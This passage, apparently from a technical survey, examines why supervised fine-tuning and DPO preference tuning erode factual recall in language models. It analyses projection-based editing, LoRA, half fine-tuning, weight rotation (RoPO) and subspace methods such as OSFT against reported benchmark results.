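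Training can make up for the lost half by moving further along the remaining direction, which never affects Milan. But the closer the keys are, the further it must move. With one old key and an overlap of $\rho$, projection leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the effect, so at an overlap of 0.99 only 2% remains. The update would then have to be fifty times as large, and it could do much more harm to any old fact that the projection didn't cover. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies the same weakness in AlphaEdit, where projection can limit the success of an edit if the new key lies largely in directions that existing keys occupy.

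Protecting every fact in this way would leave no room to learn. A square matrix of GPT-3's width has 12,288 columns, so 12,288 linearly independent old keys span its entire input space, and the only update that satisfies the condition is zero. A model of that size probably stores many more than 12,288 facts.

Nobody has a complete list of the old keys. It would have to include every fact in every wording, since "Which country is Milan in?" and "Milan is a city in" can produce different keys. Methods instead estimate which directions the old keys use. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes old keys sampled from a background corpus. *EvoEdit* (2025) calls an exact calculation intractable and works from the covariance matrix $K_0K_0^\top$, which records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Almost every direction is used at least slightly, so methods use a threshold to decide which ones count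 as free. Protection is therefore approximate, and probably weakest for obscure facts, whose keys are less likely to appear in the sample.

In a deep network, the output of one layer becomes the key for the next. If every trained matrix preserves its outputs for its own old keys, the next layer also receives its old keys unchanged, and the final answer stays the same. But if one layer changes those outputs, later layers receive keys that their projections may not cover. Protecting more directions leaves less room to learn, so all practical methods that confine training to a subspace have to balance the two.

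### One trainable number can change every answer

The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to the possible damage. Suppose all keys share a component $\mu$, a vector of length 1, as they do in Palit and colleagues' model, where $\alpha$ sets how alike the keys are. Consider the update

$$\Delta W = c\,v\,\mu^\top,$$

in which the vectors $v$ and $\mu$ are fixed and $c$ is the only number that training can change. The rest of each key is nearly at right angles to $\mu$, so the update adds about $c\sqrt{\alpha}\,v$ to the output for every key. Let $v$ raise Greece by 1 over every other country, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. With $c = 1$, Greece gains about 0.71 on every question about a place's country. The model will now answer "Greece" wherever the right answer led it by less than that, whether the question is about Milan or Lima.

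Rank-one LoRA can learn an update of this form. In the experiment on OLMo 2, removing one direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the missing facts, which suggests that real training produces similar updates.

A change to many parameters can also be harmless. In the earlier example, Milan's key is (1, 0), so the answer about Milan depends only on the first column of $W$. Training could change every number in the second column without affecting that answer.

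In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026) added random matrices of varying size, with ranks from 4 to 256, to a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and measured how well it still predicted ordinary text. The model's loss on that text depended on the size of the added matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), not on its rank. The loss stayed low for small additions and rose beyond a certain size.

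Rank did matter in actual LoRA training, apparently because learned updates don't point in random directions. Koubbi and colleagues measured how closely the updates lined up with the strongest direction of each pretrained value matrix, on a scale where a random update scores 1. The learned updates scored consistently above 1, and those of ranks 8 and 32 lined up more closely as training went on. So a low-rank update can concentrate its effect on a direction that the pretrained model relies on heavily. The researchers measured forgetting by general text prediction, so their results don't show how many facts the model lost.

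Under their theory, the same change can be harmless in one model and damaging in another. In their simplified transformer, the vectors for all the tokens gather around the strongest direction of the value matrix as they pass through the layers. If a two-by-two value matrix has 1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.1 to both zeros turns the strongest direction by about 32 degrees. The same addition turns it by only about 6 degrees if the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.1.

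Small changes can also grow from layer to layer. Koubbi and colleagues compared the Qwen model's hidden states with and without its LoRA update. The first layer where they differed by more than 20% moved from around layer 28 early in training to around layer 16 by the end, so the later part of the network received noticeably different inputs.

### What a weight penalty misses

The size of the update for one new fact is $\eta\,\|u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\|\,\|k_{x_j}\|$. No old key appears in this expression, so a plain penalty on the size of weight changes is the same whether or not the update disturbs an old fact. Kaplan and colleagues give this as the reason the L2 penalty had so little effect in their experiments.

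An output constraint depends on how much the probabilities of the answers change. If Italy and Greece are the only possible answers for Milan, a margin of 0.5 gives Italy a probability of 0.62. The update with an overlap of 0.1 lowers this to 0.60, a KL divergence of about 0.001. The update with an overlap of 0.7 lowers it to 0.45, a divergence of about 0.06, which is some fifty times larger even though both updates change the weights by the same amount.

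A comparison on 10,000 name-like places fits this account. Kaplan and colleagues set the L2 penalty so that its gradients were about as strong as self-distillation's. The model still lost about 10 points on the held-out facts, as it did with no penalty. With self-distillation, it lost about 3 points, and the internal vectors of the held-out places drifted only as far as they had with random identifiers.

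Self-distillation compares outputs only on the training examples, so it doesn't test the Milan question directly. It can still protect the Milan answer, because the Bergadena question affects Milan through their overlap, and limiting the change to one also limits the change to the other. If the constraint halves the push on the Bergadena question, the effect on Milan falls from 0.7 to 0.35, too small to overcome a margin of 0.5. But a constraint on prompts that have little in common with factual questions may do nothing to limit a harmful change that comes from elsewhere.

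Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses information about old facts, but it considers each parameter separately. Suppose the old key is (0.71, 0.71). Both entries matter equally, so EWC penalizes changes to the weights attached to either one equally. An update along (0.71, 0.71) has its full effect on the old fact, while an update of the same size along (0.71, −0.71) has none, yet EWC penalizes both the same amount. This may partly explain why EWC kept only slightly more facts than the plain L2 penalty did.

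### Where the associative memory is too simple

Kaplan and colleagues present their model as a guide to which facts suffer more, not to how many a network will lose. It assumes small training steps and a single store of facts, although they extend it to several layers, each with its own overlaps. It keeps the keys fixed, but the measured drift shows that they move. It also assumes that output directions are random, that no two new facts have the same answer, and that none of the new answers is the right answer to the old question. The place-name experiments break the last two assumptions because the same countries appear repeatedly.

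The measured similarities don't fully fit the formula either. If they are the relevant overlaps, $S_h$ is at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3.

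One possible explanation is that much of the 0.45 cosine comes from a component that nearly all names share. The new places were spread evenly over many countries, so the updates' effects through that component would largely cancel, as they did in Palit and colleagues' experiments when the new answers came from the whole range. Lasting damage would then come only from the more specific overlap between a new name and an old one. A raw cosine combines both kinds of overlap, so it doesn't reliably predict how much a model will forget.

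### The same calculation for DPO

These experiments all used SFT or random changes, but the overlap argument extends to DPO with a small change. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the model's scores. For a token in the preferred answer, it has the same form as in SFT, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model learns the preference. For a token in the rejected answer, the sign is reversed. Where the two answers first differ, the text before them is identical, so the terms for the model's own prediction cancel. In the associative memory, the step for that token is

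$$\Delta W = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(u_w - u_l)\,k_x^\top, \qquad \Delta = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l).$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the output directions of the preferred and rejected tokens, and $k_x$ is now the key for the text before them. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same pattern for the readout weights of single-token answers, where the updates for the preferred and rejected answers are exact opposites. After the first token where two answers differ, the model continues from different text in each, so the keys differ and the updates no longer cancel.

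The update still changes the output for an old fact in proportion to the overlap of the keys, but the direction of the change is different. How far a step favours Greece over Italy depends on how closely $u_w - u_l$ lines up with the difference between those two countries' output directions. If the preferred answer begins with "Certainly" and the rejected one with "No", the two differences probably don't line up closely, and a single step should barely affect the stored fact about Milan.

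The steps could still add up if the preferred responses in many pairs share the same tone, because the steps wouldn't cancel out. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as approximately a shift of hidden states along one fixed direction, but cautions that the gradient formula alone doesn't guarantee a common direction when the pairs differ. The number of facts that change in practice depends on the overlap between chat prompts and factual questions, but Kaplan and colleagues measured overlap only between place names.

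## Freezing and rotation tried in preference tuning itself

The most direct test is to freeze some parameters during DPO and then measure factual recall, but few studies seem to have done this. Several studies restrict parameters during DPO, but most of them measure only how well the model learns the preference, or they test retention with multiple-choice questions. The clearest exception is half fine-tuning, whose DPO results cover only two models, both from the Llama 2 family.

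### Resetting half of a chat model

Half fine-tuning came from an experiment that involved no training. Hui and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and reset half of the weights in its transformer blocks to their pretrained values. They did not change the embeddings or the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. The table shows the results, where "general ability" is the average over six tests: MMLU, school mathematics, reasoning, questions about supplied passages in several languages, truthfulness and coding.

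| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Average of three factual tests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 3.3 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Chat model, half reset | 21.3 | 13.7 | 36.2 |
| Pretrained model | 40.2 | 22.9 | 34.4 |

The reset closed just under half of the gap in factual scores and kept just over half of the gain in general ability. Because the reset copies weights from a model that still has the facts, it doesn't show whether the chat model had lost them or still had them but didn't produce them in its answers. Some of the rise in factual scores may also come from shorter answers, since the chat model's very low TriviaQA score probably reflects its wording more than its knowledge.

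The results depended somewhat on how Hui and colleagues chose which half to reset. The reset in the table covered half of each kind of matrix. When they instead picked matrices at random from the whole model, the factual average rose only to 11.3, and the school mathematics score fell from 26 to 8.

### Freezing half of the weights during DPO

Half fine-tuning applies the same idea before the damage happens. At the start of each training stage, it randomly chooses half of the attention and feed-forward matrices in each block, plus one of the block's two normalisation layers, and freezes them for the whole stage. The rest are trained. The next stage gets a new random choice, so a matrix frozen during SFT may be trained during DPO. The embeddings and the output layer are always trained.

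Hui and colleagues started their main DPO runs from SFT models trained with every parameter updated. The full and half-frozen runs therefore share a starting point, and the difference between them comes from the DPO stage alone. Hui and colleagues also tried resetting half of the weights after full DPO.

| Model and training | Average of three factual tests | General ability | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
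|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after full SFT | 14.7 | 41.0 | 7.0% |
| 7B, full DPO | 10.7 | 41.9 | 10.7% |
| 7B, half-frozen DPO | 12.5 | 41.7 | 9.1% |
| 7B, full DPO, then half reset | 12.6 | 41.5 | 8.4% |
| 13B, after full SFT | 4.9 | 47.2 | 8.3% |
| 13B, full DPO | 2.3 | 47.4 | 11.6% |
| 13B, half-frozen DPO | 2.9 | 48.2 | 11.7% |
| 13B, full DPO, then half reset | 3.5 | 47.7 | 12.6% |

The 7B model lost 4.0 points under full DPO, and freezing avoided 1.8 of them (45%). The 13B model lost 2.6 points, and freezing avoided 0.6 of them (23%). The 13B model had so few matching answers left after SFT that its result is weak evidence for or against freezing.

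General ability hardly changed, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has learned from preference data. AlpacaEval is a better one, and on it the half-frozen 7B model gained 43% less than it did with full DPO, while avoiding 45% of the factual loss. Stopping a full DPO run partway might have given a similar result. The 13B model is more encouraging, since freezing half of it did not reduce its AlpacaEval gain. However, the test has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about one point, and the differences between full and half-frozen DPO could be noise for both models.

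The study doesn't compare half-frozen DPO with early stopping, a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$, so it doesn't show whether freezing did better than training less.

Freezing half of the weights in both stages might seem better still, since half-frozen SFT left the 7B model with a factual average of 18.1 instead of 14.7. But when Hui and colleagues ran half-frozen DPO from that model, its factual average fell to 9.1, below the 10.7 of the model fully trained in both stages. The higher starting point didn't survive DPO. (In the 13B model, freezing in both stages ended at 3.3, against 2.3 for full training.)

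At least part of that 9-point fall probably comes from how the model words its answers. The same 7B model's score on questions about supplied passages also fell, from 52.3 to 43.9. Those passages contain the answers, so the fall suggests wordier replies rather than forgotten facts. Exact match, which is used on the factual tests, penalises extra words even more.

### Which half to freeze

In SFT, Hui and colleagues repeated half fine-tuning of the 7B model with five different random halves of the parameters frozen. The factual average ranged only from 17.8 to 18.3, and general ability from 42.6 to 42.9. They conclude that the method is insensitive to which parameters it freezes.

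The experiment can't show that facts have no particular location in the network, because the five halves are too similar. Each one freezes exactly half of the attention matrices in every block and about half of each kind of feed-forward matrix. With 32 blocks, a random draw will usually freeze between 13 and 19 of the 32 down matrices. Even if every fact were stored in the down matrices, each half would still protect roughly half of the facts.

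Another SFT experiment compared choices that differ more. In their runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Hui and colleagues varied which attention matrices they froze.

| Attention matrices frozen | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full SFT) | 26.9 | 52.7 | 58.7 |
| Random half, as usual | 29.7 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| All query and key matrices | 28.5 | 57.9 | 40.1 |
| All value and output matrices | 30.1 | 60.9 | 45.2 |

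All three restricted models recalled more facts than the fully trained one, so the benefit doesn't depend on one kind of attention matrix. But two of them dropped more than 13 points on MMLU. Since the same models did better on trivia, the drop may come from trouble with multiple-choice questions rather than lost facts.

A short calculation suggests why many different halves give a similar benefit. For small updates, the change in the score $s$ of any answer is approximately a sum over parameters:

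$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i.$$

Setting a random half of the $\Delta\theta_i$ to zero halves this sum on average, whether $s$ is the score of "Italy" in answer to the Milan question or of a polite opening in a chat reply. Random freezing therefore weakens wanted and unwanted changes alike. The trainable half can move further to compensate, and because the preference data guide that extra movement, it may recover some of the wanted change without disturbing as many facts. The 7B results suggest that little of this happened, and the 13B results are compatible with more of it.

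Smaller changes can't be the whole explanation, though, because halving the learning rate in SFT had not preserved recall. More freezing didn't always help. With 39% of the block weights trainable in the Llama 2 7B model, SFT left a factual average of 14.8, about the same as full SFT. With 61% trainable, the average was 18.0. Freezing the embeddings and output layer along with the usual half lowered the average from 18.1 to 13.7. Hui and colleagues conjecture that those two layers hold information closely related to world knowledge and so need to adapt during training.

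### Which layers learn the preference

A more selective approach would freeze the layers that hold facts and train the ones that learn the preference. That requires knowing where preference learning happens, and the evidence differs between models.

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) compared preference tuning at different depths of a model. They used DPO to train LoRA matrices on the attention layers of one group of neighbouring blocks at a time, in Qwen 2.5 7B (28 blocks) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 blocks). Each run used 10,000 preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

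Training only the lowest nine blocks of the Qwen model lowered the DPO loss on unseen pairs from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.692, so those blocks learned almost nothing on their own. Training blocks 13 to 21 (counting from zero) worked best, lowering the loss to 0.675. In the Llama model, the best group was somewhat closer to the input, from block 6 to block 16, and reached a loss of 0.656. The loss for Llama's two deepest groups stayed above 0.681.

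Chen and colleagues also spread the same number of trainable parameters over all the blocks, to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of trainable parameters. Training the middle third gave a lower loss than spreading them out, by 0.009 in Qwen and 0.006 in Llama. The difference in Qwen is large compared with the total improvement, which was under 0.02.

A lower loss didn't reliably mean better answers. In Llama, two AI judges preferred the spread-out version's answers even though its loss was higher. They also preferred LoRA of the usual rank in every block to LoRA in the selected group, which trains about a third as many parameters. Human raters showed no clear preference between those two. In Qwen, neither the judges nor the human raters showed a clear preference between the selected group and every block.

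*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports a different pattern for Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning only the top layers brought small gains, which fits Chen and colleagues' results for that model, but tuning only the bottom layers brought large ones. Freezing the lower layers could therefore hinder preference learning in some models, even though Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the lowest layers during SFT protected old answers.

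How far weights move isn't enough to determine which layers to freeze. After sequential SFT on eight tasks, Hui and colleagues found no significant difference between how far shallow and deep layers had moved. A layer can also greatly affect answers without moving far, as shown by the one-number update that changed every answer about a place's country.

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) freezes all the original layers, including the output layer, then inserts one new layer and runs DPO on that layer alone. The paper presents the frozen layers as preserving the model's language abilities. Removing the new layer does recover the original model with all its facts. With the new layer in place, however, the frozen layers after it receive changed hidden states, so the model's factual answers can still change.

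None of these layer experiments shows how many facts the model kept. The closest test that Chen and colleagues describe is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores depend partly on knowledge, but a model can also score well by being cautious.

### Sparse updates without a restriction

Full DPO may already leave most parameters nearly unchanged. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, propose two causes, based on an approximation that treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters near the starting point.

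Later in DPO training, only some of the preference pairs contribute much to the update. The DPO gradient scales each pair's contribution by the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair. By the time a pair's margin $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5, the factor is about 0.007, or about a seventy-fifth of its original value. The pairs that the model has not yet separated well therefore determine most of the direction of the remaining updates.

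The other cause is that the preferred and rejected answers in a pair pull many parameters in opposite directions by similar amounts. These pulls largely cancel, so the remaining update is concentrated in fewer parameters.

In experiments on GPT-2, Sasaki and Sato found that DPO caused up to 35 times less interference between tasks than SFT did. That would leave less damage for freezing to prevent. DPO also lowered factual scores less than SFT in the Llama 2 results, but the difference was only about twofold in the 7B model and fourfold in the 13B. GPT-2 is also a small, old model, and interference between tasks isn't the same as a loss of factual recall.

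### Rotating the weights

Rotation restricts how weights may change rather than which ones. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) introduced RoPO in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. The method keeps the DPO loss, which implicitly constrains the model's outputs, and adds a constraint on the weights. They were concerned that DPO can lower its loss by making rejected answers extremely improbable, which may lead to long, repetitive answers and to forgetting.

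RoPO treats each column $w_i$ of a weight matrix as a neuron with a length and a direction. It freezes the original directions $\hat w_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$ and trains two things: a length $m_i$ for each neuron, and one rotation matrix $R$ that turns all the directions together. The new neuron is

$$w_i' = m_i\,R\,\hat w_i, \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

Because the same $R$ turns every direction, the angle between any two neurons stays the same:

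$$(R\hat w_i)^\top (R\hat w_j) = \hat w_i^\top R^\top R\,\hat w_j = \hat w_i^\top \hat w_j.$$

A general rotation of a space with $d$ dimensions has about $d^2/2$ free numbers. RoPO uses fewer by combining $d-1$ rotations, each in the plane of two neighbouring coordinates, with a pair of reflections that act on all the coordinates. A square matrix then needs $4d-1$ trainable numbers, including the lengths. At a width of 4,096, that is 16,383 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Yang and colleagues apply RoPO only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, so they train 0.015% of the model's parameters and freeze all the feed-forward layers.

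Yang and colleagues justify the method by claiming that some of a model's knowledge lies in the angles between neurons, an idea from earlier work on image generators. As evidence, they measured how tightly the neurons' directions cluster in early attention layers. DPO made them cluster more, especially with a small $\beta$, while SFT spread them out. They take the clustering as a sign of forgetting. But in Hui and colleagues' Llama 2 models, SFT lowered factual scores more than DPO did, which is hard to explain if clustering is the main cause of forgetting.

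Preserving the angles between neurons doesn't preserve their outputs either. For example, the neurons (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) output 1 and 0.6 on the input (1, 0). If $R$ rotates both neurons by 30 degrees, the angle between them is unchanged, but the outputs become 0.87 and 0.12. In general, the new output is $m_i\,\hat w_i^\top(R^\top x)$, so the old directions act on a rotated input. A stored fact is safe if the rotation barely moves the input that retrieves it. The angle constraint doesn't require this, but DPO's own output constraint and the small number of trainable parameters may keep the rotation small.

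### The retention tests for RoPO

Yang and colleagues tested retention in two experiments on Llama 3 8B. In the first, they trained the model on eight commonsense question sets, then applied SFT and preference tuning on chat data, and tested it on the eight sets again. In the second, they tuned the model on preference pairs about mathematics and tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage.

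| Training | Chat experiment: AlpacaEval 2 | Chat experiment: eight commonsense tests | Maths experiment: school maths | Maths experiment: ARC | Maths experiment: HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.4 | 85.0 | 75.1 | 58.9 | 81.3 |
| Full DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 81.1 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 58.7 | 81.3 |

RoPO kept the old scores at least as well as LoRA did and learned more of the new task in both experiments. But full DPO lost only 1.2 points on the commonsense tests and 1.7 on ARC, so there was little forgetting to prevent. The chat experiment started from a model that had not yet gone through SFT on chat data, so SFT may account for part of the small loss there.

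All eight tests offer a choice of answers, so none of these scores measures free recall. One of the tests, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage. ARC depends more on knowledge than most of the others, but like MMLU it tests only whether a model can recognize the right answer.

Yang and colleagues found that some of the models' replies gave the content of an option instead of naming the option, and that others said only that they didn't know. They conclude that overfitting in preference tuning had made the models forget the format of the task, so some of the losses weren't losses of knowledge. The BoolQ scores support this. Two variants of DPO, SimPO and R-DPO, lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 33.6% and 25.3% respectively. Guessing between yes and no would score about 50%, so these models must often have given replies that the scoring didn't accept. RoPO scored 74.7%, which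 shows that it kept the format. Whether RoPO would also preserve the answer to an open question about Milan remains untested.

### What DPO with LoRA gives up

The LoRA runs give a second measure of how much a narrow restriction lowers answer quality. Yang and colleagues trained rank-4 LoRA matrices on the query and value matrices, with about twice as many trainable parameters as RoPO. They used UltraFeedback, the same preference dataset as Hui and colleagues, and had a GPT-4o model judge the answers against GPT-4's.

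| Training | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard / MT-Bench | Llama 2 13B: AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard / MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.5 / 5.4 / 12.8 | 2.3 / 4.4 / 8.7 |
| Full DPO | 9.7 / 14.7 / 14.8 | 8.0 / 11.2 / 15.0 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 / 11.2 / 16.0 | 5.1 / 9.7 / 6.2 |
| RoPO | 11.4 / 16.0 / 24.0 | 8.9 / 13.8 / 22.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, LoRA achieved about half of full DPO's gain over SFT in both models. It also scored below full DPO on every other test except for Mistral on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

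How far LoRA falls behind full DPO depends on how the score adjusts for answer length. The AlpacaEval 2 figures above are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Yang and colleagues also report a cruder figure, the win rate multiplied by the ratio of GPT-4's average answer length to the model's. The Arena-Hard and MT-Bench figures use this method. By this cruder measure, LoRA and full DPO are almost level on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, at 10.0 and 10.2, because the LoRA model's answers were much shorter. Undoing the multiplication suggests that LoRA's unadjusted win rate was about 30% lower than full DPO's.

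RoPO trained half as many parameters as LoRA and still beat full DPO on all three tests in both models, so a small number of trainable parameters doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning a preference. The learning rate may account for some of the difference between RoPO and LoRA. Yang and colleagues used 0.001 for RoPO and 0.00002 for LoRA. Although the two methods train different kinds of parameters, LoRA might have learned more with a higher rate, and it might also have forgotten more.

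## Low-rank and subspace updates

In DPO, LoRA learned less of the preference than full fine-tuning did, so if it preserves more facts, that might only be because it trained the model less. Studies of models learning new tasks have examined this trade-off between learning and forgetting more closely, but they use SFT or further pretraining, not preference tuning, and mostly measure old abilities with multiple-choice tests. They are therefore better evidence of how narrow updates behave in general than of how many facts a preference-tuned model would keep.

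### Learning less and forgetting less

The common claim about LoRA goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman, Portes and colleagues. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They also tried SFT on questions with answers, using about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to every attention and feed-forward matrix, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They also varied the length of training, so each method gives a curve instead of a single point.

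They measured new learning with 164 programming problems and a set of school maths problems. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande (identifying which noun a pronoun refers to).

| Training | Best score on the new task: full / LoRA rank 256 | Old abilities after training: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 (rank 256) |
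| Code, SFT | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 (rank 256) |
| Maths, SFT | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 (rank 256) |

Each row's two pairs of scores can come from different points in training. LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. It caught up in SFT, but on code it did so only at rank 256. At the more usual ranks of 16 and 64, it scored 35.8 and 41.7 on the programming problems after four passes over the data. LoRA kept far more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics.

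Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal scores on the new task, and found that for code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. In SFT, LoRA of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and forgot less. In continued pretraining, LoRA forgot less at any programming score that both methods reached, though it needed more data to reach that score.

There was no such advantage for mathematics. The two curves for continued pretraining roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning had seen about 4 billion tokens, after which it learned much more without forgetting more. In SFT, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off than LoRA. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the pattern varies too much between datasets to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

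They suggest that low ranks work better for mathematics because word problems in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is. Preference data are also mostly ordinary prose, so preference tuning may resemble the mathematics runs, where there was little forgetting for LoRA to prevent. Consistent with this, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, even at lower ranks, when they trained on the Tülu V2 mixture, which Hui and colleagues also used for SFT.

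The difference in learning may come from the limit on rank. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA update. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* also attributes weaker learning to the fixed low-rank subspace, and proposes training in a series of subspaces, each orthogonal to those used for earlier tasks.

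Kaplan and colleagues provide the closest comparison of factual retention at equal learning. In their experiments, rank-64 LoRA learned as many new facts as full fine-tuning and kept about 5 points more of the old ones.

### A low forgetting score with little learned

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Pandey trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four classification tasks in sequence: whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Forgetting was measured as the average drop in accuracy on the first three tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of the sequence. Over five repetitions, it averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and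 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA.

But final accuracy averaged 64.5% with full fine-tuning and only 59.5% with LoRA. The model that forgot far more still ended up better at the tasks. The two pairs of numbers together show how much each model had learned in the first place. If $A$ is the final average over $N$ tasks and $F$ is the average forgetting on the first $N-1$, then the average accuracy just after learning each task was

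$$A + \frac{N-1}{N}\,F.$$

| Training | Average forgetting | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.6 | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 15.5 | 67.0% | 78.6% |

LoRA had learned about 19 points less, a gap almost as large as the difference in forgetting. It may have learned almost nothing. Each task has two labels, and always choosing the more common one would score about 60% on average on the standard validation sets. This experiment is therefore very weak evidence that LoRA protects anything.

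The learning rate may explain the result. Pandey used the same low rate of 0.00002 for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found it crucial to tune the rate for each. Models trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) learned about as much as those trained with full fine-tuning and forgot somewhat less, but the EWC runs used different random seeds, so that comparison is looser.

Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to freezing parameters, not to low rank. Models with 86.5% or 93% of their parameters frozen forgot about as much as fully tuned ones, and forgetting dropped sharply only when more than about 95% were frozen. Training only the final classifier also caused little forgetting. With so few trainable parameters, though, these models may have had the same problem as LoRA and learned little.

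### LoRA forgetting more than full fine-tuning

LoRA doesn't always forget less. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), cited by Sliwa and colleagues, found that some training settings led LoRA to add strong new directions to the weight matrices that didn't align with the pretrained ones. These directions caused the extra forgetting.

*Sculpting Subspaces* (2026), by Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, reports a clear exception. They trained the Llama 2 7B chat model on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks including coding, arithmetic and work in several languages. The table adds the same calculation as before. O-LoRA is a LoRA variant that keeps the low-rank updates for different tasks nearly at right angles to one another. Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) is Nayak and colleagues' own method.

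| Training | Average forgetting | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.3 | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| LoRA | 24.6 | 9.2% | 30.7% |
| O-LoRA | 6.2 | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| OSFT | 7.1 | 48.4% | 54.6% |

Models learned about equally well with LoRA and full fine-tuning here, but forgot three times as much with LoRA. Both methods did badly compared with separate models trained on one task each, which averaged 57.6%, so better settings might change the comparison. The result still shows that a low rank does not guarantee less forgetting. In the same study's experiments with T5, an older model, LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning after five tasks (43.7% against 28.5%) but lower after fifteen (1.6% against 7.4%).

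OSFT reduced forgetting only slightly compared with full fine-tuning, and O-LoRA reduced it a little more. OSFT's main advantage was learning much more of each new task. It trained about 56% of the parameters, compared with about 3% for LoRA, so its better balance between learning and forgetting didn't come from training fewer parameters.

### Protecting the strongest directions

OSFT chooses what to protect by singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

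$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each pattern responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. OSFT freezes the strongest patterns and trains the weaker ones. The share it freezes in layer $l$ is

$$r_l = 0.1 + I_l\,(0.8 - 0.1),$$

where $I_l$ scores how similar the layer's outputs are to its inputs. A layer with similar inputs and outputs mainly passes information along, and Nayak and colleagues argue that disturbing it does more damage.

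They describe the update as the ordinary gradient $G$ minus the part that lies in the protected directions on both sides:

$$G_{\mathrm{proj}} = G - U_h U_h^\top\, G\, V_h V_h^\top.$$

The columns of $U_h$ and $V_h$ are the protected output and input directions. The formula alone can still let an update change the output for a protected input. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first direction is protected, and every entry of the gradient is 1. The formula removes only the gradient's top-left entry, so one step still changes the second number of the output for (1, 0), an input that lies entirely in the protected direction. The paper's implementation is stricter because it trains only the weaker patterns and keeps them at right angles to the frozen ones. Only the matrix's bottom-right entry can then change, and the output for (1, 0) stays the same.

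Neither version protects an old fact whose key is (0, 1). OSFT ranks directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them, not by which ones old facts use, so it meets the zero-effect condition only for keys that lie within the protected directions. Nayak and colleagues support their choice with earlier evidence that changes along strong directions tend to raise the loss most, and they argue that weak directions contribute little to a model's behaviour. But even if removing a weak direction does little harm, strengthening it could still disturb old answers.

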